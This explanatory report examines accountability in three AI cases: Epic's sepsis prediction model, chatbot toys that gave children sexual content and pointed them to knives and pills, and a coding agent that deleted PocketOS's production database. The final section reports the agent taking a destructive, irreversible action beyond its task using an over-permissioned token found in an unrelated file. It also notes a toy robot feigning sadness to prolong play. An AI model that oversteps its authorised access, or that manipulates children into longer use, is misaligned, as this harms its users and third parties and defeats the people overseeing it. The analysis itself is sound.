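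Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or about 7%. At the researchers' threshold score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%). It also raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18% of the total), and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. The table scales these results down to 1,000 hospital stays.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
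| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Staff who examined all 181 flagged patients would find about one case of sepsis in every eight. This creates a risk of alert fatigue, where people who get many false alarms stop taking them seriously. The percentage of correct predictions would be a poor measure of the model, because software that never raised an alert would be correct for 934 of the 1,000 patients, while the Epic model was correct for 797.

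The count of 22 correct alerts overstates how much the model helped, because doctors had given most of those patients antibiotics in good time anyway. Only about 5 of the 22 had not received them by three hours after sepsis began, and an alert could most plausibly have changed the treatment for these patients.

### Two definitions of sepsis

Epic and the Michigan researchers got such different results largely because they defined sepsis differently. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary between hospitals and even between departments. It dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and left out the model's scores from after a clinician had acted.

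The timing matters because the first version used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order can raise the patient's score, and the model then seems to have predicted a case the doctor had already found. Such a model can do well in a test on past records and still be little help to the doctor.

Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong and said the two sides disagreed about how to define the onset of sepsis. A hospital could therefore have read an accurate information sheet and still expected far more from the model than it would get.

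### Why the same model does better in some hospitals

The model's performance varied widely elsewhere too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside tests of the first version with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. The model caught 14.7% of the sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

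Some of this variation comes from the patients. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. One plausible reason is that very ill patients often have a fever, a fast pulse or abnormal blood results whether or not they have sepsis, so the scores of those with and without it overlap more. Sepsis also seems easier to predict in people who arrive with an infection than in those who catch one during a long stay.

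Epic could not have learned all this from its own data, which came from three health systems. To measure how the model performed in hundreds of other hospitals, Epic needed to know which of their patients developed sepsis and when. Each hospital had that information about its own patients but not the full details of the proprietary model.

A hospital can still test a model without knowing how it works if it has the scores, the patients' records and someone who can choose a sound definition of sepsis and do the statistics. A university hospital employs such people, but many smaller hospitals don't. In the first section's terms, this is mainly a case of unequal knowledge. Misplaced reliance may have made it worse, since a hospital could easily take Epic's figures as proof that the testing was finished.

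### The revised model

Epic's second version, released in 2022, replaced the single formula with a large set of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It also let hospitals fine-tune the model on data from their own past patients, so a hospital can now be an adapter as well as a deployer. Fine-tuning targets the cause of the problem, because hospitals can fit the model to local outcomes without Epic having to know them in advance.

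Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version at four large health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using 227,091 patient visits between 2023 and 2025. Some of the researchers had also worked on the 2021 study. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, while the old one, running silently on the same patients, had 0.65 to 0.84. This time the results supported Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, which the company gave the researchers in a video call.

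| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

One alert threshold can't suit every hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to alert at a score of 14 and Emory at 37. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss many more cases.

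A high AUC doesn't guarantee useful alerts either. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but only a fifth of its flagged patients had sepsis, compared with a quarter in Oregon. Sepsis is so rare at MetroHealth that even a low rate of false alarms produces more false alerts than correct ones. If sepsis were as common there as in Oregon and the error rates stayed the same, about half of the flagged patients would have it.

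The last row of the table reflects Epic's advice that hospitals disregard scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These were 30% of all cases at Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of the total.

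For the cases it caught, the new version gave a median warning of 2 to 10 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. But the alerts remain a burden, because staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 of them to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce their number without making each alert more likely to be right.

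All four health systems in the study fine-tuned the model before using it, so the results don't show how well it works for a hospital that skips this step. The researchers also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

Many hospitals were still using the original model four years after the Michigan study and three years after the better version came out. In August 2025, Epic told the researchers that more than 100 organisations still used the original, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one.

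### Which hospitals test their models

The sepsis model is one of many predictive models that hospitals use. In *Health Affairs* in January 2025, Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. About 65% of the hospitals surveyed, or 1,696, used predictive models connected to their health record software, MedTech Dive reported. Of these, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own data. Only 44% had tested for bias, meaning whether a model works less well for some patient groups than others, Healthcare Dive reported.

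By these percentages, about 660 hospitals used predictive models without reporting a local accuracy test, and about 950 without reporting a test for bias. These figures are only a rough guide to how many hospitals had tested a clinical tool, because the survey relied on self-reports and also covered models for billing and scheduling, where an error usually does less harm than a missed case of sepsis.

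Local testing was more common in hospitals that had developed their own models, had high profit margins or belonged to a larger health system. Hospitals that relied on their record vendor's model tested less, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Safety requires the opposite, because hospitals that buy a finished model know less about what went into it than hospitals that build their own, and so have more to learn from a test.

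Rural hospitals and hospitals in deprived areas were less likely to use predictive models. Hospitals that don't use them avoid the risks of an untested model but also miss any benefits.

The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists several reasons Nong and colleagues suggested for why hospitals may skip testing. Testing costs money and takes technical skill. Hospitals may also have no financial incentive to test, underestimate the harm or believe that nobody requires testing. Better information from the vendor would help hospitals estimate the harm, but they would still have to pay an analyst to do the testing.

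*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of hospitals using predictive AI rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. By June 2026, the health sector was asking the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for help evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).

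### A duty to disclose, and its repeal

HHS had already tried to give hospitals more information. It certifies health record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some programmes under Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*. A condition of certification therefore affects almost all hospitals.

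A rule called HTI-1 added such a condition for predictive tools, including AI, that vendors supplied as part of certified software. From January 2025, vendors had to give users 31 facts about each tool, which the rule called source attributes. These included who developed and funded the tool, its intended use, the uses it was unsuitable for, and the data the developer trained and tested it on. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that vendors had to describe these facts in plain language and make them available on screen or through a link. Vendors also had to manage the tool's risks. The rule did not require hospitals to read the information or test anything, whereas EU law gives some duties to deployers.

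A model card like this would have helped a hospital somewhat when it was considering the first sepsis model. Staff could have seen that the training data came from a few health systems and asked whether those patients resembled their own. They would still have had to test the model themselves to find out how many cases it missed.

In December 2025, HHS proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would have dropped both the disclosure and the risk management requirements. It would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, HHS said that nobody had shown that the model cards were clinically useful, and it also cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The first reason was weak, since the model cards had been required for only a year.

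HHS released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It removes 14 criteria, fewer than half of those the department had planned to remove, but it still repeals the model card requirement. Vendors' duties to disclose the 31 facts and manage the tools' risks end on 28 December 2026.

According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), HHS's main argument is that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients. HHS also argues that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and it considers algorithm safety a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for a federal rule against discrimination. HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) adds that easier certification will bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice. This is a serious argument because one company serves more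 than half of the customers in this market.

HHS expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, the present value of about $108 million a year in perpetuity (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The total covers all the changes to certification, so it doesn't show how much the model cards cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health record software, welcomed several of the changes but did not mention the model cards in its statement.

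A large majority of the public comments opposed the repeal. Some pointed out that the model cards were mainly for the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, rather than for a doctor on a night shift. Nonalgorithmic, a physician's commentary site, makes the same point. A hospital's AI committee could ask for the card before it approved a tool and later compare the vendor's promises with the results. This answers the department's main argument well, because the number of clinicians who open a card is a poor measure of its value to a committee. But the commentary gives no figures for how often committees used the cards, so the cards' benefit remains uncertain.

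The opponents have a stronger argument about the remaining rules. Many decision-support tools inside health record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so only the rule against discrimination applies to them. A sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases in every group of patients would not violate that rule. No federal requirement now obliges the vendor to keep monitoring a predictive tool's performance after a hospital starts using it.

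A Medicare pilot called WISeR shows what a buyer can learn by checking. AI vendors in six states help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, but the figure was 84% after human clinicians reviewed the cases. In the first three months, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently wrong denials. The public learned of this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. The vendors earn part of their pay from the savings on denied treatments, so this case, unlike the sepsis one, also involved an obvious conflict of goals.

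Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts, ask for them again with every update and record which alerts their staff override. A large university hospital can probably negotiate such terms and has people who can use the information. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power, and even with all 31 facts it would still need someone to test the model on its own patients.

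## Toy makers put general-purpose chatbots into children's toys

Parents who buy a talking toy are even less able than a small hospital to test its AI, and they often can't find out which model it uses. In November 2025, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), a consumer group, reported that a $99 teddy bear called Kumma would discuss sex in explicit detail and tell its user where to find dangerous objects at home. The toy maker FoloToy had built the bear on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use its own chatbot, ChatGPT.

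### What PIRG tested

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports that PIRG bought four toys with built-in chatbots. One couldn't stay online long enough to test. The other three were Kumma, Miko 3 (a small wheeled robot for ages 5 to 10) and a plush rocket for ages 3 to 12. The rocket's maker, Curio, calls it Grok, but it is unrelated to xAI's chatbot of the same name.

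These toys record the child's voice, send the words over the internet to a language model and speak the reply. An earlier talking toy, Mattel's Hello Barbie from 2015, picked its replies from thousands of lines that people had written in advance. A language model composes a new reply each time, so nobody can check all the replies before the toy goes on sale.

In short conversations, all three toys mostly avoided adult subjects. Miko 3 and Grok refused most questions about dangerous objects, although Miko 3 told a tester where to look for matches with the user's age set to five. Kumma, which had no age setting, listed likely places to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags.

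The toys differed more in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. Grok stayed within its limits. Miko 3 remembered almost nothing from one question to the next, so a conversation couldn't drift far. But Kumma went into graphic sexual detail and brought up subjects that the testers had not mentioned.

The testers were adults, some of them persistent, and Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions. They also found that a toy could answer the same question differently when asked again. Their results therefore show that Kumma could talk this way, but not how often a child would hear it. The comparison between the toys is more useful. All three ran on commercially available language models, so a toy maker's own choices can make a large difference.

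OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days for violating OpenAI's policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling Kumma and announced an audit of the model's safety, content filters and data handling. GB News' *Children taught about kinks, BDSM and where to find knives* reported that FoloToy also suggested PIRG might have tested a bear with older software. FoloToy soon extended the pause to all its AI toys, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund told its supporters.

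By 12 December the bear was back on sale. PIRG tested it again and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual practices, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, an article on the technology site Ars Technica. If FoloToy could fix these faults within a month, it could probably have fixed them before selling the bear.

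OpenAI's suspension could not have solved the whole problem, because owners could switch Kumma to other companies' models on a web page. The toy's most detailed instructions for lighting a match came from a model made by the French company Mistral.

### What each party wanted and knew

In this chain, the toy maker is the integrator. It also does much of a deployer's work, because it keeps running the service after the sale. FoloToy sold Kumma through its own website, but families buy many similar toys through online marketplaces.

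| Party | Wants | Knows | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, such as OpenAI | Fees for model access; no scandal | Its model's general weaknesses | Ask what customers are building; watch for misuse; cut off access |
| Toy maker, such as FoloToy | Sales and subscriptions | That children will use the toy; its own prompt and filters | Test the toy; restrict topics, memory or length of play; choose another model |
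| Marketplace, such as Amazon | Commission; customers' trust | The seller, the listing, complaints | Demand evidence before listing; remove the toy; contact buyers |
| Parent | A safe and entertaining present | The advertising and the age label | Choose another toy; listen in |
| Child | Someone to play with | Only what the toy says | Stop playing |

The sepsis model failed in hospitals partly because each side lacked facts that the other had, but here the most important fact was public. In August 2025, three months before PIRG's report, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". FoloToy knew that children would talk to the bear for as long as they liked, so by Thompson's standard it should have expected this kind of failure.

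Misplaced reliance explains more of this case. When PIRG asked OpenAI about children's toys, the company pointed to its usage policies, which require customers to "keep minors safe". OpenAI also provides tools for detecting harmful content, but Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toy makers have to use them. Parents also had reasons to assume that somebody had checked the toys. The industry's trade association points out that all toys sold in the United States must meet strict safety standards, and a parent could easily assume that these cover what a toy says. But when Tangermann (2026) described the market a year later in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*, no such rules covered toys' conversations.

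Toy makers also have a motive to keep children talking, because longer play makes a subscription easier to sell. Miko charges $14.99 a month for extra content and rewards daily play with virtual gems. FoloToy was introducing a subscription at $4.90 a month. When testers tried to end a conversation with Miko 3, the robot sometimes looked scared or told them it would be sad. Prolonging conversations is risky because safeguards tend to fail in long ones.

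Parents can't easily choose a safer toy, because makers tell them so little. Curio named the AI companies OpenAI and Perplexity only in the fine print of its privacy policy, as firms that might receive a child's data. Miko's packaging and product page did not name the model. In January 2026, 67 organisations and 42 individuals signed a letter asking toy companies to be more open. Fairplay (2026), the children's advocacy group that led the letter with PIRG, complained that buyers can't find out which model a toy uses, how the maker tested it or what happens to the recordings.

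### Age limits and who checks them

AI developers set age limits for their own chatbots but sell access to the same technology on different terms. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their chatbots, and that Anthropic requires users to be at least 18. OpenAI told PIRG that no one under 13 may use any of its models, yet it lets several toy makers use them in products for young children, provided the toy makers protect those children.

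Google's terms are stricter and forbid developers from using its Gemini models in services directed at people under 18, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. PIRG nevertheless found five toys whose sellers claimed to use Gemini and more than 20 whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's models. Some of these claims are doubtful, since a famous name helps to sell a toy. But Murray and colleagues had already found a Google case study that seemed to imply that Gemini helps filter the replies of Miko's toys.

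In a report published in March 2026, PIRG examined how AI developers vet their customers. Its researchers signed up for access as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card, even though the company's name included "AI Toy". Only Anthropic asked how the researchers would use the model and whether their product was for minors. The researchers then built a chatbot that imitated a talking teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes each time.

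A question on a form would give the developer a list of customers who say they are making products for children. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, was surprised that the companies did not want such a list. The developer could monitor those customers' accounts more closely and ask them for test results. The question won't stop a toy maker that lies, but a false answer would give the developer a clear reason to close the account.

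OpenAI replied that its rules protecting minors apply to every developer, that it acts against those who break them, and that it runs automatic classifiers to detect harm to minors. Unlike a form, this monitoring covers what a toy does after launch. But OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after PIRG published its findings, so either the classifiers failed to flag the bear's conversations or nobody acted on the warnings in time.

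Outsiders cannot easily verify the suspension. In March 2026, FoloToy was still advertising access to GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model, while OpenAI said the company was still cut off. The advertising may have been false, or FoloToy may have opened an account under another name. Landymore also suggests that it may have used one of OpenAI's open models, which require no account. OpenAI has little to lose by cutting off a small toy maker, unlike when it enforces a usage policy against a customer as powerful as the Pentagon. Weak enforcement here would therefore more likely come from poor checks than from fear of losing business.

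### More failures, and the shops respond

Other tests in 2026 found similar faults in other toys. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews children's media, tested Miko 3, Bondu and Curio's Grem, and judged 27% of the toys' replies unsuitable for children (*AI Risk Assessment*, 2026). That share depends on what the testers asked, so it may be different in ordinary use. But the result shows that the makers that did better in PIRG's first test had not solved the problem.

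PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its November 2026 report. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), two of them, the $120 GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous objects, and their filters became less reliable as conversations went on. PIRG had earlier found the same weakness in Kumma, and OpenAI had described it before that. PIRG had also criticised an Alilo bunny in December 2025, so bad publicity does not reliably make a toy maker fix its product.

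In Britain, the news site Byline Times found at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale with no evidence of safety testing. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reported that one of them, a plush bunny for toddlers, had given sexualised answers. Amazon began removing it after the site's enquiries. The lack of evidence doesn't prove that all 28 toys were unsafe or untested, but buyers had no way to tell. Later that month, 52 members of the UK Parliament called for such toys to come off sale until someone proves them safe (Mortimer, 2026, *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*).

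On 23 November 2026, more than 150 organisations and experts demanded that Amazon and eBay have makers prove a toy is safe before it reaches children, instead of withdrawing toys one at a time after harm. They counted about 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site, according to Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026).

Amazon responded within about ten days by removing most chatbot toys for children from its US marketplace, including products from Miko, Curio, GoLabs, Alilo and Contixo. Amazon says that brands selling AI toys must now get its approval in advance and meet additional safety and privacy requirements (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). Fairplay welcomed the removals but said that a few toys had been missed and that Amazon had not explained how it would approve brands in future. The removed brands include both makers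 whose toys did better than Kumma in 2025, so parents can infer little about how a toy compares with others from its absence on Amazon.

eBay had not followed by 2 December. It has since announced a worldwide ban on chatbot toys for children, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Your Kid's AI Friend Was Delisted, Not Recalled*.

California is going further than the marketplaces. It will pause sales of AI chatbot toys for children under 16 from 1 January 2027, according to ToyNews Online's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026). The pause will last four years, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*. Consumer advocates want other states to pass bans too, because they don't trust companies to decide what is safe for children, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026).

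A ban removes the need to decide who should test new toys, but it also keeps any well-made ones off the market. Murray and colleagues criticise the current toys, but they also mention a study in which a chatbot helped primary school children learn English. A ban for one age group also gives sellers a reason to relabel their toys for a different age group. Common Sense Media found toys labelled for ages 13 and over whose advertisements showed children aged 3 to 8. Amazon still sells AI companions for adults.

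### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists who study law often argue that whoever could have prevented an accident at the lowest cost should be responsible for it. For AI toys, one could reasonably argue that this is the developer, the toy maker or the marketplace.

A handful of developers supply the leading models, while Murray and colleagues cite a figure of more than 1,500 AI toy companies in China alone. A developer knows its model's weaknesses, can see the requests that toys send to its servers and can stop a toy from using its model without a recall. Asking every new customer whether a product is for children would take almost no effort.

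However, a toy maker that one developer turns away can go to another, as Kumma's menu of models showed, or run an open model on its own computers, where no developer would monitor it. A developer also can't judge the finished toy from the model alone.

The toy maker can see the finished toy and knows that its users are children. It can limit the toy's memory, as Miko did, restrict the subjects it discusses, or return to scripted lines. It can also find many faults by talking to the toy. According to Fairplay, Cross said toy makers could easily have spotted many of the problems PIRG found. PIRG needed no special access, and its longest conversations with Kumma lasted about an hour.

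Rarer faults take more work to find. In an invented example, a toy gives a seriously unsuitable answer in one conversation out of 100. A maker that tries 20 conversations has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of seeing nothing wrong. If it then sells 10,000 toys and each child has ten conversations, about 1,000 conversations will include such an answer. To have a 95% chance of catching the fault, the maker would need about 300 test conversations. If each takes an hour and costs $30, the test costs $9,000, which is 90 cents per toy for a maker that sells 10,000 but $18 per toy for one that sells 500. Software that plays the child could make testing much cheaper, though somebody would have to repeat the tests whenever the model changed.

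The stronger objection to relying on toy makers is that the worst of them have the least reason to make their toys safe. A small company that sells abroad under an unknown name can close and start again under another. Even a careful maker has to build on a model trained on adult material, and Common Sense Media argues that safety layers added afterwards leave gaps.

Marketplaces have power over those companies, since an unknown brand may have few other ways to reach buyers. Amazon can require evidence from every seller at once, and it removed dozens of toys within days. But a marketplace knows little about how a toy behaves, and it often loses track of what it has removed. After Amazon took down one plush bunny, the toy was back within 48 hours under another seller, according to the British group Alliance 4 Children. Which?, a British consumer group, first warned marketplaces in 2020 about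 baby sleeping bags that posed a serious risk of suffocation, and years later it found 35 such bags across several marketplaces. More than 90% of the toys it bought for another investigation were illegal to sell in the UK, according to its *Over 90% of toys we bought from online marketplaces 'illegal' to sell*. A marketplace also can't stop a company from selling through its own website, as FoloToy did with Kumma.

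The toy maker can do the testing most cheaply, but the developer is best placed to check at low cost that it happened. A developer could refuse access for children's products until it had seen test results from long conversations with the finished toy. This would cost the developer far less than testing every toy itself, and it would cover companies that never sell through Amazon. Marketplaces would still need to demand the same results, mainly to catch toys that run on open models. The arrangement would also address the main cause of the problem, which is that OpenAI relies on toy makers and parents rely on everyone else.

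### Toys already in children's bedrooms

Removing a toy from a website stops new sales but does not affect the toys families already own. BSI, the British standards body, found in a May 2026 survey that half of children already had AI toys. This figure is surprisingly high and may reflect a broad definition of "AI toy", but even a much smaller share would be a lot of toys.

In a recall, buyers normally learn about the danger and can get a refund, repair or replacement. According to Murray and colleagues, virtually all toy recalls in the United States are voluntary, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission has no automatic power to order one. So a family whose toy disappears from Amazon may never learn why. Brinsa notes that neither Amazon nor eBay has explained what will happen to toys already sold. The coalition of 150 groups had asked both companies to offer refunds.

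Chatbot toys are easier to fix than most dangerous products because the model runs on remote servers. A toy maker can change the prompt, the filters or the model for every toy at once, without asking parents to send anything back. But if retailers delist a toy, a fix may become less likely, because a company that has lost its main sales channel has less money to maintain filters. If the company closes, the toys may stop working. If the developer instead cuts off access to the model, the toy maker can switch to another one, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and parents might not notice.

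Delisting a toy also doesn't delete the recordings it has made of children. A toy maker may hold months of private conversations, and its suppliers may hold copies. Amazon knows who bought each toy through its site, so it could at least write to those families, explain what the tests found and tell them how to ask the toy maker to delete the recordings.

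## A coding agent deletes a company's database

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools, so unlike a chatbot in a toy, it can read files and run commands on a computer. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage bookings, vehicles and payments.

Four organisations were involved in the deletion. Anthropic, the developer, trained the model, Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor, the integrator, built the model into a coding tool. PocketOS used the tool on its own software, so it was both deployer and user. Railway, a cloud host, stored PocketOS's data, and its systems carried out the agent's command, but it supplied none of the AI. The rental businesses and the people who had booked cars were affected third parties.

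### From a login problem to a missing database

The day after the deletion, PocketOS's founder, Crane, gave the fullest account in a post on the social network X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

Software companies usually run one copy of their product for customers, called production, and another where programmers try out changes, called staging. The agent was doing a routine job in staging when it found login details that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk on which Railway stores a customer's data.

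To do this, the agent had to use Railway's API, the interface through which other programs send Railway commands. The API carries out a command if it comes with a valid token, a long string of characters that works like a password. The agent found a token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent sent one command with the token, and Railway's API immediately deleted the volume that held the production database.

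The backups attached to the volume disappeared with it, and the newest other copy that PocketOS could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had a record of their bookings. PocketOS loaded the old copy, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild the missing months of data from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company Stripe was still billing some newer customers whose PocketOS accounts no longer existed.

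More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and both he and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said it took 30 minutes once they were in contact, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. If so, PocketOS spent most of the outage waiting to reach someone who knew that Railway had another copy.

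Reports differ on the date. AI Incident Database's *Cursor* gives 24 April, which matches Crane's post. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

### What the agent's "confession" is worth

Crane had an incentive to blame other companies, since his customers were angry and he had already contacted lawyers. His post also contradicts itself in places. It quotes Cooper's reply to a public message and later complains that Cooper has not responded publicly. But Railway has confirmed the central facts. In the blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway engineer Abdelwahab reproduces the command and agrees that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the API deleted the volume immediately. Only Crane has described how PocketOS had set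 up Cursor.

The agent's explanation for the deletion is the most famous part of the story but also the least reliable. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database, it listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had "guessed" that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presents this as an admission on the record.

A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes anything else, by continuing the text it has been given. Here that text included the rules, the command and a question from the owner of the deleted database. An apology listing each broken rule was a likely continuation, whatever had caused the deletion. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* is similarly sceptical, and points out that agents run on the same obsequious models as chatbots.

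The reply is still useful as a list of things to check. For example, one rule it quotes forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, and deleting a volume at a cloud host is not a git command, so the rule as worded did not clearly cover what happened. A log of what the agent did and wrote before the deletion would be much better evidence of the cause, but Crane's post reproduces only the final command.

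### What each organisation was counting on

Anthropic's safeguard was the model's training, which should make Claude follow the rules that integrators and users give it. PocketOS relied heavily on this safeguard. Crane stresses that the company was paying for Anthropic's flagship model, apparently assuming that a more capable model would be safer. But Anthropic could not have known that PocketOS kept a powerful token in an ordinary file, or that Railway would delete a volume immediately.

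Cursor offered several safeguards of its own. Crane quotes its documentation, which describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from harming production and a Plan Mode in which the agent can only read files until a person approves its plan. Cursor also recommended human approval for sensitive operations. Crane's post does not make clear whether PocketOS was using Plan Mode or had allowed the agent to run commands without asking. This is the biggest gap in the account, because without that information readers can't tell whether Cursor's safeguards failed or PocketOS had switched them off.

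Even with its guardrails on, Cursor could not have known what was on the volume or what the token allowed, but the command's name, "volumeDelete", was a strong hint that it was destructive. Cursor also knew that its restrictions could fail. According to Crane, a member of its team acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode in December 2025, after an agent deleted files even though the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING".

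In the days that followed, Tom's Hardware saw no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

Railway had a good safeguard against mistaken deletions, but only on its website. When someone deleted a volume there, Railway kept the data for 48 hours in case they changed their mind. The API had no such delay. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts had always depended on the API to carry out their requests, and that it handled the agent's request the same way. Railway assumed that anyone who held a token knew what they were doing with it. It could not tell that this request came from an agent, or that nobody at PocketOS wanted the deletion. However, it was already encouraging customers to connect agents to its service, and had promoted a new way to do so the day before, so it should have expected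 an agent to delete something by mistake.

Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions on an old part of the API. Abdelwahab conceded more, writing that Railway's process for creating tokens had made it too easy to choose one with more access than the work required.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a safer token. Crane writes that every Railway token gives complete control. Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, including a token for a single project that customers can restrict to one environment, such as staging. Both may be partly right, because Railway's narrower tokens limit which projects or environments the holder can act in, while Crane wanted to limit which actions the holder can take. A token for staging alone would presumably have protected the database. But if PocketOS needed to manage web addresses in production,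 it would have needed a token that works there, and even one restricted to production might have allowed the agent to delete the volume.

They also disagree about backups. Crane says Railway kept them on the same volume as the data, and quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. The recovery shows that at least one recent copy survived, but PocketOS didn't know about it, and nobody at Railway told Crane for more than a day.

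### The case against PocketOS

PocketOS left a token in a file that the agent could read, without having checked what the token could do. The token could delete the company's production database. Railway, which hosted the database, also held PocketOS's only recent backups, and its documentation warned that they would be lost if the volume was lost. Crane criticises the agent for a similar failure, acting without checking what the deletion would affect.

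Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, faults the company for using the agent on live systems instead of keeping it strictly in a test environment. Crane says PocketOS had assigned the agent to staging. But Jacobs is right that the agent was not strictly confined there, because an agent's reach depends on which files and passwords it can find, whatever task it has been given.

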